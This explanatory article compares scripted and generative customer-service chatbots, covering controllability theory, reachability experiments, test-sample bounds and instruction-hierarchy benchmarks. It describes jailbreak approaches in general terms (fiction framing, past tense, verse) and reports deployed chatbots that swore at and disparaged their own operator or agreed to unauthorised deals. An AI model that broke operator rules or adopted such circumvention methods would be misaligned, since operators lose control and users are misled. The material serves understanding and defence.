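# Scripted and generative chatbots: how far each can be constrained, and how users test the limits

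## What is a scripted chatbot, and what is a generative one?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation with its user in text or speech. Companies use chatbots heavily in customer service to handle common questions before staff have to. In a scripted (or rule-based) chatbot, people wrote the replies in advance, together with the rules for choosing among them. A generative chatbot composes each reply word by word with a language model, a system that predicts which word is likely to come next. The organisation that puts a chatbot in front of users is called the operator, and the developer of the underlying language model is often another company. Whether a chatbot is scripted or generative determines how much control the operator has, and what happens when a user tries to talk the chatbot into something the operator never intended.

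Scripted chatbots are much older than generative ones. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program that looked for keywords in a typed sentence and used rules to turn the sentence into a reply, roughly as a psychotherapist would. Later rule languages extended this method. ChatScript, which Bruce Wilcox released in 2011, lets an author group patterns and replies by topic and includes about 2,000 ready-made sets of words that share a meaning. Assistants for practical tasks used a different method. GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977, treated a conversation as a form to fill in. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an appendix to a textbook on language technology, credits GUS with the design that dominated industrial dialogue systems for over thirty years and reached phones, with Apple's Siri, around 2010. After OpenAI introduced ChatGPT in 2022, companies in nearly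 every sector began to use large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, in their customer-service chats.

An invented delivery company can illustrate both kinds of chatbot. A customer types in the chat window on its website, "Where is my parcel?"

### The scripted parcel chatbot

The program first has to work out what the customer wants. Its designers have drawn up a fixed list of user purposes, or intents, such as tracking a parcel, rearranging a delivery or reporting damage. The simplest way to match a message to an intent is a handwritten pattern. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an alarm clock whose pattern for setting an alarm matches "wake me", "set an alarm" or "get me up". The parcel chatbot's tracking pattern might match "where is" or "track" followed by "parcel", "package" or "delivery". Most systems use a classifier instead. The designers label many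 example sentences with the right intent, and a machine-learning program trained on those examples assigns an intent to each new sentence. A classifier may well assign the right intent to "My stuff never came", even though the sentence contains none of the pattern's words. This kind of learning does not make a chatbot generative, because it affects only which prewritten reply the customer gets.

To find a parcel, the chatbot needs details as well as an intent. Each task has a form, called a frame, with slots for the details it requires, such as a tracking number and a postcode. Each slot has a prewritten question and a type, so a postcode slot accepts only text in the format of a postcode. The program searches the user's message for anything that fits a slot. "Where is my parcel?" fills neither slot, so the chatbot sends the question attached to one of them, "What is your tracking number?"

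The customer answers with a string of digits, which alone doesn't show what the customer wants. The program can use it only because it keeps a dialogue state, a running record of the current task, the slots filled so far and the user's latest move. When the state is "tracking, number requested", the program puts the digits in the tracking-number slot and asks for the postcode. According to Jurafsky and Martin, early commercial systems simply asked questions until all the slots were full, then queried the database and reported back through a hand-built template. The company's template might read "Your parcel is [status] and should reach you on [date]", with the database supplying the status and date.

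Often the program is unsure what it has received. Jurafsky and Martin describe speech systems that set three thresholds, α < β < γ, on the confidence of the recogniser:

- Below α, the system rejects the utterance.
- From α up to β, it asks the user outright whether it has understood correctly.
- From β up to γ, it confirms in passing, by working its interpretation into the next question.
- At γ and above, it goes ahead without confirming anything.

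A text chatbot can apply the same scheme to its classifier's confidence. When confidence is lowest, it gives a stock reply called the fallback, such as "Sorry, I didn't understand that. I can help with tracking, redelivery and damaged parcels." Weizenbaum's ELIZA already had a fallback. When it found no keyword, it printed what he called a "content-free remark" or, under certain conditions, went back to an earlier transformation.

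A scripted chatbot can still select the wrong reply. If the classifier files a damage report under tracking, the customer gets an approved sentence that answers a question he did not ask. Engineers measure errors in the extracted details, or slots, with the slot error rate, which is the number of slots the program wrongly inserted, deleted or substituted, divided by the number of slots in the correct analysis. If the program gets the tracking number right but the postcode wrong, the rate is 1/2.

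Templates are also only partly prewritten, because they have gaps. One of Weizenbaum's rules matches "you", followed by any number of words and then "me". It turns "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you", copying whatever stood between "you" and "me" into the reply without checking it. The parcel template is safer because only the company's database fills its gaps.

### The generative parcel chatbot

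For this version, the company has written a system prompt instead of a reply about tracking. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the software places before the conversation in the text the model reads. The customer does not normally see it. The instructions might be to help customers with deliveries, keep to that subject, be polite and brief, and not promise refunds. System prompts can be long, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reports that the one for Anthropic's Claude runs to thousands of tokens.

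A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model works by predicting the next one. For the parcel question, the software joins the system prompt, any earlier turns of the conversation and the new message into a single text, with markers to show where each part begins. It splits this text into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers, perhaps 768 or 1,024 long. The lists pass through a neural network, whose internal values were set during training, and the network returns a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a special token that ends the reply.

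Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the picking with the words "So long and thanks for". In their example the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Sampling means drawing the next word at random in those proportions. Suppose "all" comes up. The model then makes a fresh prediction, in which "the" has 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" was 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. A whole reply works the same way. If c stands for everything already in the text, system prompt included, then

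P(w₁ … wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. In effect, it raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. At T = 0.5 those of the four words above become about 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, and as T approaches zero the model picks the most likely word practically every time. Unless the temperature is very low, two customers who send the same message can easily get different replies.

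The model cannot locate a parcel by itself, because its training text cannot contain today's deliveries. A fluent guess at an arrival date would be a hallucination, the field's term for generated text that is factually wrong. A usable version needs access to the tracking database. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers add actions, such as a search, to the things the model can generate. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the text as further context. So the generative chatbot also asks for a tracking number, in wording that nobody prepared, then generates a lookup and writes a sentence using the result. It does not need a form with slots to keep its place, because the network processes the earlier conversation along with each new message.

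The model learns to answer questions, and to refuse some of them, through several stages of training. In pretraining, it predicts the next token across billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and each error slightly changes its internal values. Pretraining alone makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model from OpenAI that was told to translate "The small dog" into French and instead continued in English about a dog crossing the road. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. Some of those responses are refusals. One example pairs a question about how to obtain somebody's social security number with a refusal on the grounds that doing so without consent is illegal.

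The next stage, preference alignment, uses pairs of responses to the same request, ranked by people or another model. Training raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, so the model also learns what not to produce. In one pair, a user asks how to embezzle money. The preferred response declines, and the rejected one starts giving advice. A refusal is therefore generated text like any other, which training has made likely after certain kinds of request. A last stage, which matters less here, rewards answers that software can check, such as those in arithmetic.

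### A poem instead of a parcel

Suppose the customer gets tired of waiting and asks for a poem about how useless the company is.

The scripted version has no intent for poems, so the classifier's best guess has low confidence and the chatbot sends its fallback reply. If the customer includes the word "parcel" in the request, a crude pattern may match it, and the chatbot will ask for a tracking number. The customer gets no poem in either case. The designers did not have to think of forbidding poems, because the chatbot can send only the reply templates in its script, which they could list in full, and none of them is a poem.

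The generative version has to decline to write the mocking poem. Its training text contained a lot of verse, and its later training favoured doing what users ask, so the poem is a natural continuation of the conversation. The developer's refusal training probably does little to stop it, since a rude poem about a delivery company is much less serious than embezzlement. The remaining constraint is the operator's instruction to keep to deliveries, which makes a reply such as "I can only help with deliveries" more probable. The user's request makes that reply less probable, and the outcome depends on the model and the rest of the conversation.

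This happened to the delivery company DPD in January 2024. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* that the chatbot had failed to connect Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, to a human. At his request, it told him a joke, then wrote a poem about a chatbot named DPD that could not track parcels and was finally shut down, which everyone celebrated. It said it was not allowed to swear, but swore when he asked it to. According to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, Beauchamp also asked it to recommend better delivery firms and to express exaggerated hatred of DPD, and it called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. One post about the exchange drew 800,000 views in 24 hours. DPD's statement blamed an error after a system update but gave no further explanation, so an outsider cannot tell whether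 the update removed the chatbot's instructions or the chatbot had them and did not follow them.

### Limits, and what it means to test them

Beauchamp's requests involved more than one kind of limit. A scope limit restricts which subjects or tasks the chatbot handles. The parcel chatbot should not write the poem, nor should it help a child with history homework, even though that would be harmless. A conduct limit rules out harmful, offensive or dangerous content whatever the subject. A question about getting prohibited goods past the company's scanners is about parcels, but the chatbot should still not answer it. An authority limit restricts what the chatbot may promise or do on the operator's behalf. If a parcel arrives a day late and the customer demands £500, the chatbot should not agree. The BBC reports that a car dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a Chevrolet for one dollar a month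 before the DPD affair.

Designers of a scripted chatbot enforce all of these limits by choosing which replies and actions to include. With a language model, most of the resistance to harmful requests comes from the developer's training, but the developer cannot know which company will deploy the model, what that company wants discussed or how large a refund it allows. The operator has to set those limits itself, in the system prompt or in the software around the model.

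Probing is saying things to a chatbot to find out where its limits lie. Circumvention is getting the chatbot to do something its limits forbid, and circumventing a conduct limit is usually called jailbreaking. A customer who asks the parcel chatbot for a limerick to see whether it will write one is probing, and if the chatbot declines, he has circumvented nothing. Another customer might get a promise of £500 without knowing that the chatbot was not supposed to make one, and so circumvent an authority limit without probing. In the DPD case, the swearing looks most like circumvention, because one of the chatbot's replies had mentioned a ban. Even that is not quite certain, because a model's account of its own instructions is also generated text and can be wrong.

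### Systems between the two types

Most deployed chatbots mix scripting and generation more than either parcel example does. DPD said that an "AI element" had worked within its chat for a number of years, and it could disable that element without shutting down the rest. Frame-based systems have been moving towards generation for some time. Jurafsky and Martin describe more sophisticated ones that generate their questions on the fly, or use a neural network to write a sentence with placeholders ("[name] has decent service") and then fill in the real name. The generative parcel chatbot also relies on ordinary fixed code to look up a delivery.

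A hybrid chatbot uses fixed rules for part of the conversation and a language model for the rest. *A comparative study of chatbot response generation* (McTear, Marokkie and Bi, 2023) compared replies from language-model chatbots with replies from traditional conversation design. It found that language models could improve the replies in some cases, and recommended combining the two. Its findings on quality concern 2023 models and are now outdated, but the recommendation does not depend on them alone, because scripts and language models fail in very different ways.

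## How far can designers know in advance what a chatbot will say?

The delivery company needs its chatbot to answer parcel questions politely and briefly, and never to promise anyone £500. Steering means getting a chatbot to produce a chosen kind of output, such as brief replies, while confinement means making sure that it cannot produce a forbidden kind, such as a promise of £500. The company can show that steering towards brief replies is possible by finding one instruction that produces them. A claim of confinement can't be proved by any number of conversations without a forbidden reply, because it covers every message that any customer might ever send, and a single counterexample refutes it.

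A scripted chatbot can give only the replies on its list, which limits how far anyone can steer it. A language model predicts its reply from the operator's instructions and the customer's message together, so if one sentence of instruction readily changes its replies, a sentence from a customer may change them too. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) describes both cases with the same mathematics, in which one text is already fixed and someone is free to choose the other. If the chosen text comes first, it works like a system prompt, and if it comes second, it works like a message sent to a chatbot that already has a system prompt. A model that is easy for the operator to steer is not necessarily easy for the user to steer, because a developer can train it to give more weight to the system prompt, but the operator cannot assume that users have no influence.

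### Reading every reply in advance

If the scripted parcel chatbot has 120 fixed replies, a reviewer who spends a minute on each can check them all in two hours and delete any sentence that promises money.

The generative version has no such list. If its replies run to 50 tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position offers 100,000 choices, and the number of possible strings is

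100,000⁵⁰ = (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰.

This number exaggerates the problem, because almost all of those strings are gibberish. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) defines a well-trained model as one that concentrates its probability on the minute fraction of strings that a person could have written. But even if only one string in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, designers would have 10⁵⁰ left to read. The model can also still produce the other strings, because the formula that turns the network's output into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Software can discard the least likely tokens before it draws one, which removes many strings, but even two candidates at each of 50 positions allow more than 10¹⁵ replies.

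At a temperature of zero, a generative chatbot in principle gives exactly one reply to each input. A reviewer still cannot check every reply in advance, because customers can type an unlimited variety of inputs and the only way to find out each reply is to run the model.

### How scripts fail

The reviewer's two hours are enough only if the 120 replies are fixed. A template filled from the company's own data is still easy to check, because six delivery statuses and thirty dates make 180 versions. A template that copies the customer's words, as Weizenbaum's ELIZA did, is much harder to check. Ten words of free text from a vocabulary of 100,000 give 10⁵⁰ versions. If the parcel chatbot confirms requests with "You would like help with" followed by whatever the customer typed, a customer can make it display an insult, or a sentence about a £500 refund, under the company's name. Designers can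 prevent this by filling templates only from lists or with input restricted to, say, digits.

Reviewers can read every reply a scripted chatbot might send, but not every message it might receive. The message "I don't want to cancel my delivery" may match the pattern for cancelling one. The chatbot then sends an approved sentence confirming the cancellation, and if the intent also triggers an action, the company cancels a delivery the customer wanted. A designer can find the worst such outcome by checking the list of replies and actions, but can only estimate how often it will happen by testing a sample of messages, because the set of possible messages is unlimited.

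An approved reply can also be false. "Our depots are open until 8 pm" was true when the reviewer approved it and became false when the company changed its hours. Customers will keep arriving after closing time until somebody edits the script, even though no model hallucinated. Other replies are true but unsuitable. A template that begins "Good news!" reads badly to someone whose funeral flowers arrived the day after the funeral. The meaning of a short reply such as "Yes, we can do that" depends entirely on the question before it. With 120 approved replies, there are up to 120⁵ possible sequences of five, or about 25 billion. The dialogue state rules out most of them, but the reviewer approved each reply individually and didn't check the sequences that remain.

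These failures complicate the common view among designers that scripts give the most control. In *Control in Hybrid Chatbots*, Rüdel and Leidner (2023) define control as the engineer's ability to determine at design time how a system will behave when it runs. They rank purely rule-based systems highest and a language model used as it comes, for instance through ChatGPT's own interface, lowest. They add that more control requires more effort. They offer no measurements, and Rüdel founded Kauz, which sells the platform the paper describes, including its rule engine.

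Rüdel and Leidner's ranking on confinement follows from the counting above, without measurements, as long as no template copies the customer's text. It still holds when the chatbot misidentifies an intent or gives outdated facts, because the designers know every sentence it can send, though not who will receive which sentence or whether it will be true at the time. Their further remark that a totally controllable system would be deterministic is less helpful. A deterministic classifier that misreads a message will misread it every time, and a language model at temperature zero is close to deterministic, but its replies are still unknown until someone runs it.

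Operators also want more from a chatbot than control in this sense. In *Evaluating Chatbot Architectures for Public Service Delivery*, Papadopoulos, Alexopoulos and Charalabidis (2025) assessed four designs against fifteen criteria, including understanding of input, error handling, legal compliance and safety. No design came out best overall. They judged a hybrid, in which software retrieves relevant documents and a language model words the answer, to be the most balanced. An operator who cared most about limiting what the chatbot can say could accept this assessment and still choose a script.

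### What can a user make a model say?

Nobody can read a language model's replies in advance, but designers can still ask which replies a user could get it to produce. Engineers study questions of this kind in control theory, which deals with how inputs move a system, such as an aircraft or a power grid, from one condition to another. The relevant concept is the reachable set, which for a chatbot means all the outputs that some sequence of user messages can produce from a given starting point. A chatbot is confined if its reachable set contains nothing forbidden, whatever the starting point.

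Soatto and colleagues applied control theory to language models in May 2023, after users had prompted a public chatbot to give replies that readers found spooky or outrageous. They treat the text the model is currently reading as the system's state, and each user turn as an input that changes it. They count two sentences as having the same meaning if a classifier puts them in the same class. In their first definition, a model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text leads to it with near certainty within a limited number of steps. They extend this idea to turns in a conversation and argue that a well-trained chatbot is controllable at the level of meaning.

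If Soatto and colleagues are right, a skilled adversary could steer such a chatbot to any meaning, including toxic ones. They say a designer can use the same property to steer the chatbot away from forbidden meanings, much as a robot's route planner avoids obstacles. However, every intervention also changes what ordinary users get. Their argument depends on the postulate that the model maps meanings to meanings almost one-to-one. They call this postulate "the most fragile element of our analysis" and say the experiments needed to test it are not yet feasible. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes the assumptions as idealised and adds that the probability of reaching a given meaning may be negligible in practice.

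Bhargava and colleagues took a more practical route and measured reachability on three early models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took passages from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and had a program search for a short prompt that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely continuation. With prompts of at most ten tokens:

- The token that really came next in the passage was reachable at least 97% of the time in all three models.
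- The 75 tokens that the model already considered most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time.
- Targets drawn evenly from the whole range, from most to least likely, were reachable 46.43% of the time in Falcon-7b.

For confinement, the most important result is that some of the tokens the model ranked least likely became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the targets that could be reached, a token's original rank had little to do with the length of prompt it needed. A reply that looks very improbable in ordinary use may therefore take only a few words of prompting to produce. The 46.43% figure is a minimum, because the search may have missed prompts that work.

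The experiment covered only single tokens, while a promise of £500 takes many. The search for the longer prompts also relied on gradients, internal signals that show how changing the input would affect the output. A customer in a chat window has no access to these. All three models are also long out of date.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs are unreachable, but only for a self-attention layer, the part of a model that lets each token's representation draw on the others. The layer's output combines a contribution from the fixed text with one from the k tokens that the user chooses. If the fixed text pushes the output more than kγ away from the target, where γ depends on the layer's internal values and on the fixed text, no choice of k tokens can bring it back. This threshold grows in proportion to k, so the theorem rules out fewer outputs when the user's message is longer.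 The theorem does not provide a comparable guarantee for a complete model.

By contrast, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) proves that, within its framework, if a model has any probability above zero of showing some behaviour, there are prompts that trigger it, and the probability of triggering it rises with the length of the prompt. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it therefore does not protect against a user who is looking for it. The framework is also idealised, so the theorem does not show how long such a prompt would have to be for a particular chatbot, or whether anyone would find it.

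### Measuring controllability

The field has grown since 2023, and Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, survey methods that steer a model through its prompts, its parameters or its internal activity. In January 2026 Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, added a way to estimate what is reachable in a conversation without looking inside the model. Their description of a conversation has four parts. There is a starting text x₀, a set U of inputs that the user may give, a model that turns the conversation so far into the next reply, and a function that measures something about the reply, such as its length or whether it is toxic. The reachable set after t turns is

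R(x₀, U, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ from U give the measured value yₜ = y }.

A system is controllable on a set of values if every starting text can reach every value in that set after the same number of turns. Since no experiment can try every starting text, Cheng and colleagues require only that at least 90% of starting texts can reach each value. They estimate the reachable set for each sampled starting text and keep only the values common to all the sets.

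Intersecting the sets of replies reachable from each opening is right for steering, because an operator wants an instruction to work wherever the conversation begins. Confinement requires combining the sets, since a forbidden reply is a failure even if it can be reached from only one opening.

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, for stories with a given degree of formality between 0 and 1. A separate neural network scored each story. If the score missed the target, the model received an automatic message with the requested and actual scores and an instruction to try again, for up to five turns. Another language model wrote the conversation openings, which were unrelated to formality.

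Without examples in the request, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The feedback often made the models overshoot. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B was asked for 25.65% formality and wrote a sentence that scored 12.27%, then one that scored 25.24%. In another, it was asked for 96.31% and kept writing sentences that scored above 99% until the turns ran out.

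Results on the other language-model tasks were equally uneven. When asked for a string of between one and ten characters, Gemma3-4B did best, covering 80% of the lengths. For sentences with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. Qwen3-4B was perfect at producing an odd or an even number on request. GenCtrl reports strong results for Gemma3-4B on that task in its main text but describes the model as not fully controllable in its appendix.

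A model that can produce a full range of outputs may also fail to produce the one a user requests. Cheng and colleagues use "calibration" to mean how closely the output matches the request. Two image generators in their tests could produce every level of colour saturation, but the level they produced had almost nothing to do with the level requested. An operator whose chatbot behaved this way could not rule out any output or reliably get a particular one on request.

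Across versions of Qwen from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, control over formality improved with size, but the largest version still missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for random output. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about leading commercial models. If the trend with size continues, leading models will be easier to steer, which may help their users as much as their operators, for the reasons given at the start of this section.

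The poor scores come from a cooperative user asking plainly for something harmless. They offer no reassurance to anyone who wants to limit what a chatbot can say, because a model that misses a requested degree of formality may still be able to promise a refund.

### How many test conversations are enough?

An operator could use the same method to look for forbidden replies. Cheng and colleagues suggest sorting outputs into just two categories, safe and unsafe. The tester draws inputs at random, runs the conversations and notes the category of each result. The number of independent runs, m, has to satisfy

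m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) ).

N is the number of categories, p is the smallest probability the tester cares about, and δ is the acceptable risk of overlooking a category at least that common. A category with probability p or more is absent from one run with probability at most 1 − p, and from all m runs with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N categories, the chance that at least one never appears is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Requiring this to be no greater than δ and solving for m gives the second term. The first term is there because m runs cannot produce more than m different categories.

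With two categories and δ = 0.05, a tester who wants to detect unsafe replies that occur at least once in a hundred conversations needs

log(0.025) / log(0.99) ≈ 367.04, so 368 runs.

Testing for unsafe replies that occur at least once in ten thousand (p = 0.0001) requires 36,887 runs. At one in a million, it requires about 3.7 million. In this range, each tenfold cut in p requires about ten times as many runs.

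The bound makes no assumptions about how the model works, and it is conservative. When Cheng and colleagues checked it on Gemma3-4B with a formality task, the formula required 104 samples, though about 40 would have been enough. The bound is practical only with few categories, because if each of the 10²⁵⁰ strings were its own category, the first term alone would require 10²⁵⁰ runs. Each reply therefore has to be labelled safe or unsafe, probably by a program, since there are 36,887 of them. The guarantee then applies to the program's labels, even where they are wrong.

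If the company carries out all 36,887 runs and finds nothing unsafe, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in ten thousand ends in an unsafe reply. A service with a million conversations a day would still give nearly a hundred unsafe replies daily at a rate just under that limit.

The larger difficulty is that the figure holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees "do not transfer" to a different distribution of inputs, a different set of starting texts or a different way of measuring the output. If the company tests with a random sample of last month's messages, the result applies to customers who write like last month's customers. A peculiar phrase might always make the chatbot promise £500 but turn up by chance in only one message out of ten million. A test with 36,887 messages would have a better than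 99% chance of missing it. A customer who discovered the phrase, or read about it on a forum, would get the promise every time, and people who keep trying different messages would make its discovery more likely.

More random testing is a slow way to find such a phrase. Bhargava and colleagues found their prompts by searching for them, as a determined user does. Cheng and colleagues say their method could be used to estimate reachable sets under hostile inputs, but they did not attempt this in their experiments.

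The classifier in the scripted chatbot has the same weakness. A test on ordinary messages can easily miss the odd wording that sends a customer to the wrong intent, and a user who looks for it may well find it. But if the templates do not copy the user's words, the reply will still be one of the 120.

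## Why do a generative chatbot's rules give way in conversation?

The parcel company's system prompt includes a rule against promising refunds, and customers can't delete that rule by typing messages. The chatbot may still promise £500, because the rule is only one influence on the next word it generates. Five features of generative chatbots allow a customer's messages to outweigh the operator's rules. The scripted parcel chatbot lacks these features or has them in a much milder form.

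### Rules and messages form one text

A scripted chatbot's rules are in its code. The chatbot only runs a customer's message through its patterns and classifier, so a customer who types a new refund policy into the chat window gets the fallback reply.

A generative chatbot receives the system prompt and the user's message as one text. The markers between them are also tokens, and they affect the reply only to the extent that the model has been trained to respond to them. Some models have no separate place for the operator's rules. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, Gemma-3-27B, whose standard format puts the system prompt inside the user's turn.

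Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compare a generative chatbot to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges. Ordinary software has had a similar problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form, and a carelessly written program runs them. Programmers solved this by making programs treat whatever users type as data, never as commands. A chatbot cannot fully adopt this solution, because some instructions from customers are legitimate, such as a request to answer in Spanish.

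### Rules are tendencies

An if-then rule in a script runs whenever its condition is met. A language model has no such rules, as the technology journalist Eva Wolfangel explained to Deutschlandfunk, a German public radio station. Each time, the model has to weigh whether a rule it has been given or the user's input is more plausible.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models on 41 pairs of rules that no reply could satisfy together, such as answering in JSON, a data format, and answering in plain prose. A short program could check which rule a reply had followed. When given only one of the rules, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the system prompt contained one rule and the user asked for the opposite, the models followed the system prompt in anywhere from 10% of replies, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 96%. An operator who tests a rule only with cooperative customers could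 therefore conclude that it works, even if it usually fails when a customer asks for the opposite.

Conflicts between instructions leave a trace in the network even when the chatbot breaks its rules. Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict which instruction Llama-3.1-8B would follow with 97% accuracy from its internal activity just before it began a reply, compared with 80% from the type of rule and the style of wording alone. In four of the conflicts, they raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% by altering that activity directly.

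### Helpfulness and refusal affect each other

A language model uses the same parameters to produce helpful replies and refusals, so training that makes one more likely can also affect the other. The designers of a scripted chatbot can add a helpful reply without changing any of its refusals.

At OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *IH-Challenge*. Their training tasks for resisting forbidden requests included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing one of these counted as a failure. When they left the harmless requests out of training, the model's average score for resisting improper instructions rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But its score for avoiding false refusals, meaning refusals of requests it should have answered, fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

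A user can exploit a chatbot's training to be helpful, for instance by claiming that a refusal will cause distress. However, better training can improve both safety and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports the company's own results, in which the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

### Training does not cover every wording

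A scripted chatbot answers an unexpected message with its fallback reply or, at worst, the wrong approved reply. A generative chatbot composes an answer to any message. It will probably refuse a forbidden request that resembles those in its refusal training, but it may not refuse one in an unfamiliar form.

According to Wolfangel, people used to get forbidden answers by presenting a request as fiction or putting it in the past tense, but both methods now rarely work. Researchers have since succeeded by turning requests into mathematics problems or verse. She says that someone has broken every chatbot so far, though this is a journalist's summary and not a measurement. Her examples suggest that developers block the methods they know about while users look for others.

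Refusal training extends beyond its own examples to some degree. Wallace and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of their training data, and their model still became over 30% more robust against them. But the operator can't tell in advance which unfamiliar wordings this protection will cover.

### Earlier turns change later replies

A scripted chatbot stores only what its designers chose to record. If it has recorded only that it asked for a tracking number, it treats a customer who has complained for an hour the same as one who has just arrived. A language model predicts each reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies.

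According to *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, when a chatbot refuses an early request, the refusal becomes part of the text and makes later refusals more likely. This can help the operator, but by the same reasoning, a small concession can make the next one more likely. Ashley Beauchamp's conversation with DPD's chatbot fits this pattern, since it went from a joke to a mocking poem, but a single conversation cannot show that the joke made any difference.

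### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers have tried to fix the first of these weaknesses by training models to give the operator's instructions priority. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed ranking the system prompt first, the user's messages second, and text from tools such as web searches last. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now long out of date, on two kinds of example.

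For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and placed them at different levels of priority. They trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it could not otherwise continue.

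Training on these examples improved robustness by up to 63% compared with the same model trained without them. Describing the ranking in the system prompt instead worked much less well. The trained model more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

OpenAI has since separated its own instructions, which rank highest, from the operator's, which come next. Guo and colleagues write the ranking as a rule about sets of replies. Let B₀ be all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be those that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. Then

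Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one reply, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the parcel company allows only polite replies about deliveries. If a customer asks for the parcel's status in rhyme, the chatbot should rhyme, because a reply can follow both the company's instruction and the customer's. It should disregard a request for help with history homework, because no reply can follow both.

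A language model can only learn to behave as if it were applying this rule, while a program could apply it exactly to sets it could list. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with a second model that kept revising its messages to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranked instruction. A simple program graded each reply. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, but general quality fell slightly. For example, GPT-5-Mini's win rate against the older o1 in chat comparisons fell from 71% to 66%.

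### How well current models keep to the ranking

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, ran a broader comparison for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security. They tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system prompt and a user, five times each. The rules covered matters such as permitted topics, forbidden words, confidential data and the use of tools, and most of the requests would have been harmless without the rule. On average, the models kept to the system prompt in 84.6% of cases. Some of the results, in per cent:

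| Model | All rules | Topic and attitude | Which tools to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.3 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 97.7 | 81.6 |
| GLM 5 | 86.3 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 95.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 72.6 | 41.3 |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6 | 93.8 | 71.0 |

The models did well on topic limits, such as the rule to discuss only deliveries. They did worst when the system prompt forbade them to use any of the tools they had been given, a rule they obeyed 53.2% of the time. An operator can enforce that rule perfectly by not connecting the tools.

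The wording of the system prompt also had a large effect. When the prompt only stated the rule, average compliance with the rule under direct challenges was 78.3%. Adding sentences that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%. Qwen 3 235B improved from 33.1% to 70.6%, so careful wording can help a weak model a lot, but its compliance was still well below average.

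Indirect requests, which lead to a forbidden reply without openly asking for it, were slightly more effective than direct ones at getting chatbots to break their rules. Average compliance with the rules was 83.1% for indirect requests and 85.8% for direct ones. Grok 4.20's compliance fell from 96.3% with direct requests to 86.3% with indirect ones, while Qwen 3 235B's was higher with indirect requests.

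McCauley and colleagues built their scenarios from templates and gave every type of rule equal weight, so an operator should not expect the same 84.6% rate with its own customers. Each scenario also contained only one user message, so the results don't cover effects that build up over several turns.

A model might obey a rule in the system prompt because it prefers that rule to the user's, not because it gives the system prompt priority. To test for this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both rules in the user's message and compared the results. Moving the operator's rule to the system prompt raised compliance with it by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and 20 in gpt-oss-20b. The move made almost no difference in two other models, and it lowered compliance by 15 to 29 points in Qwen2.5-7B and two Llama models.

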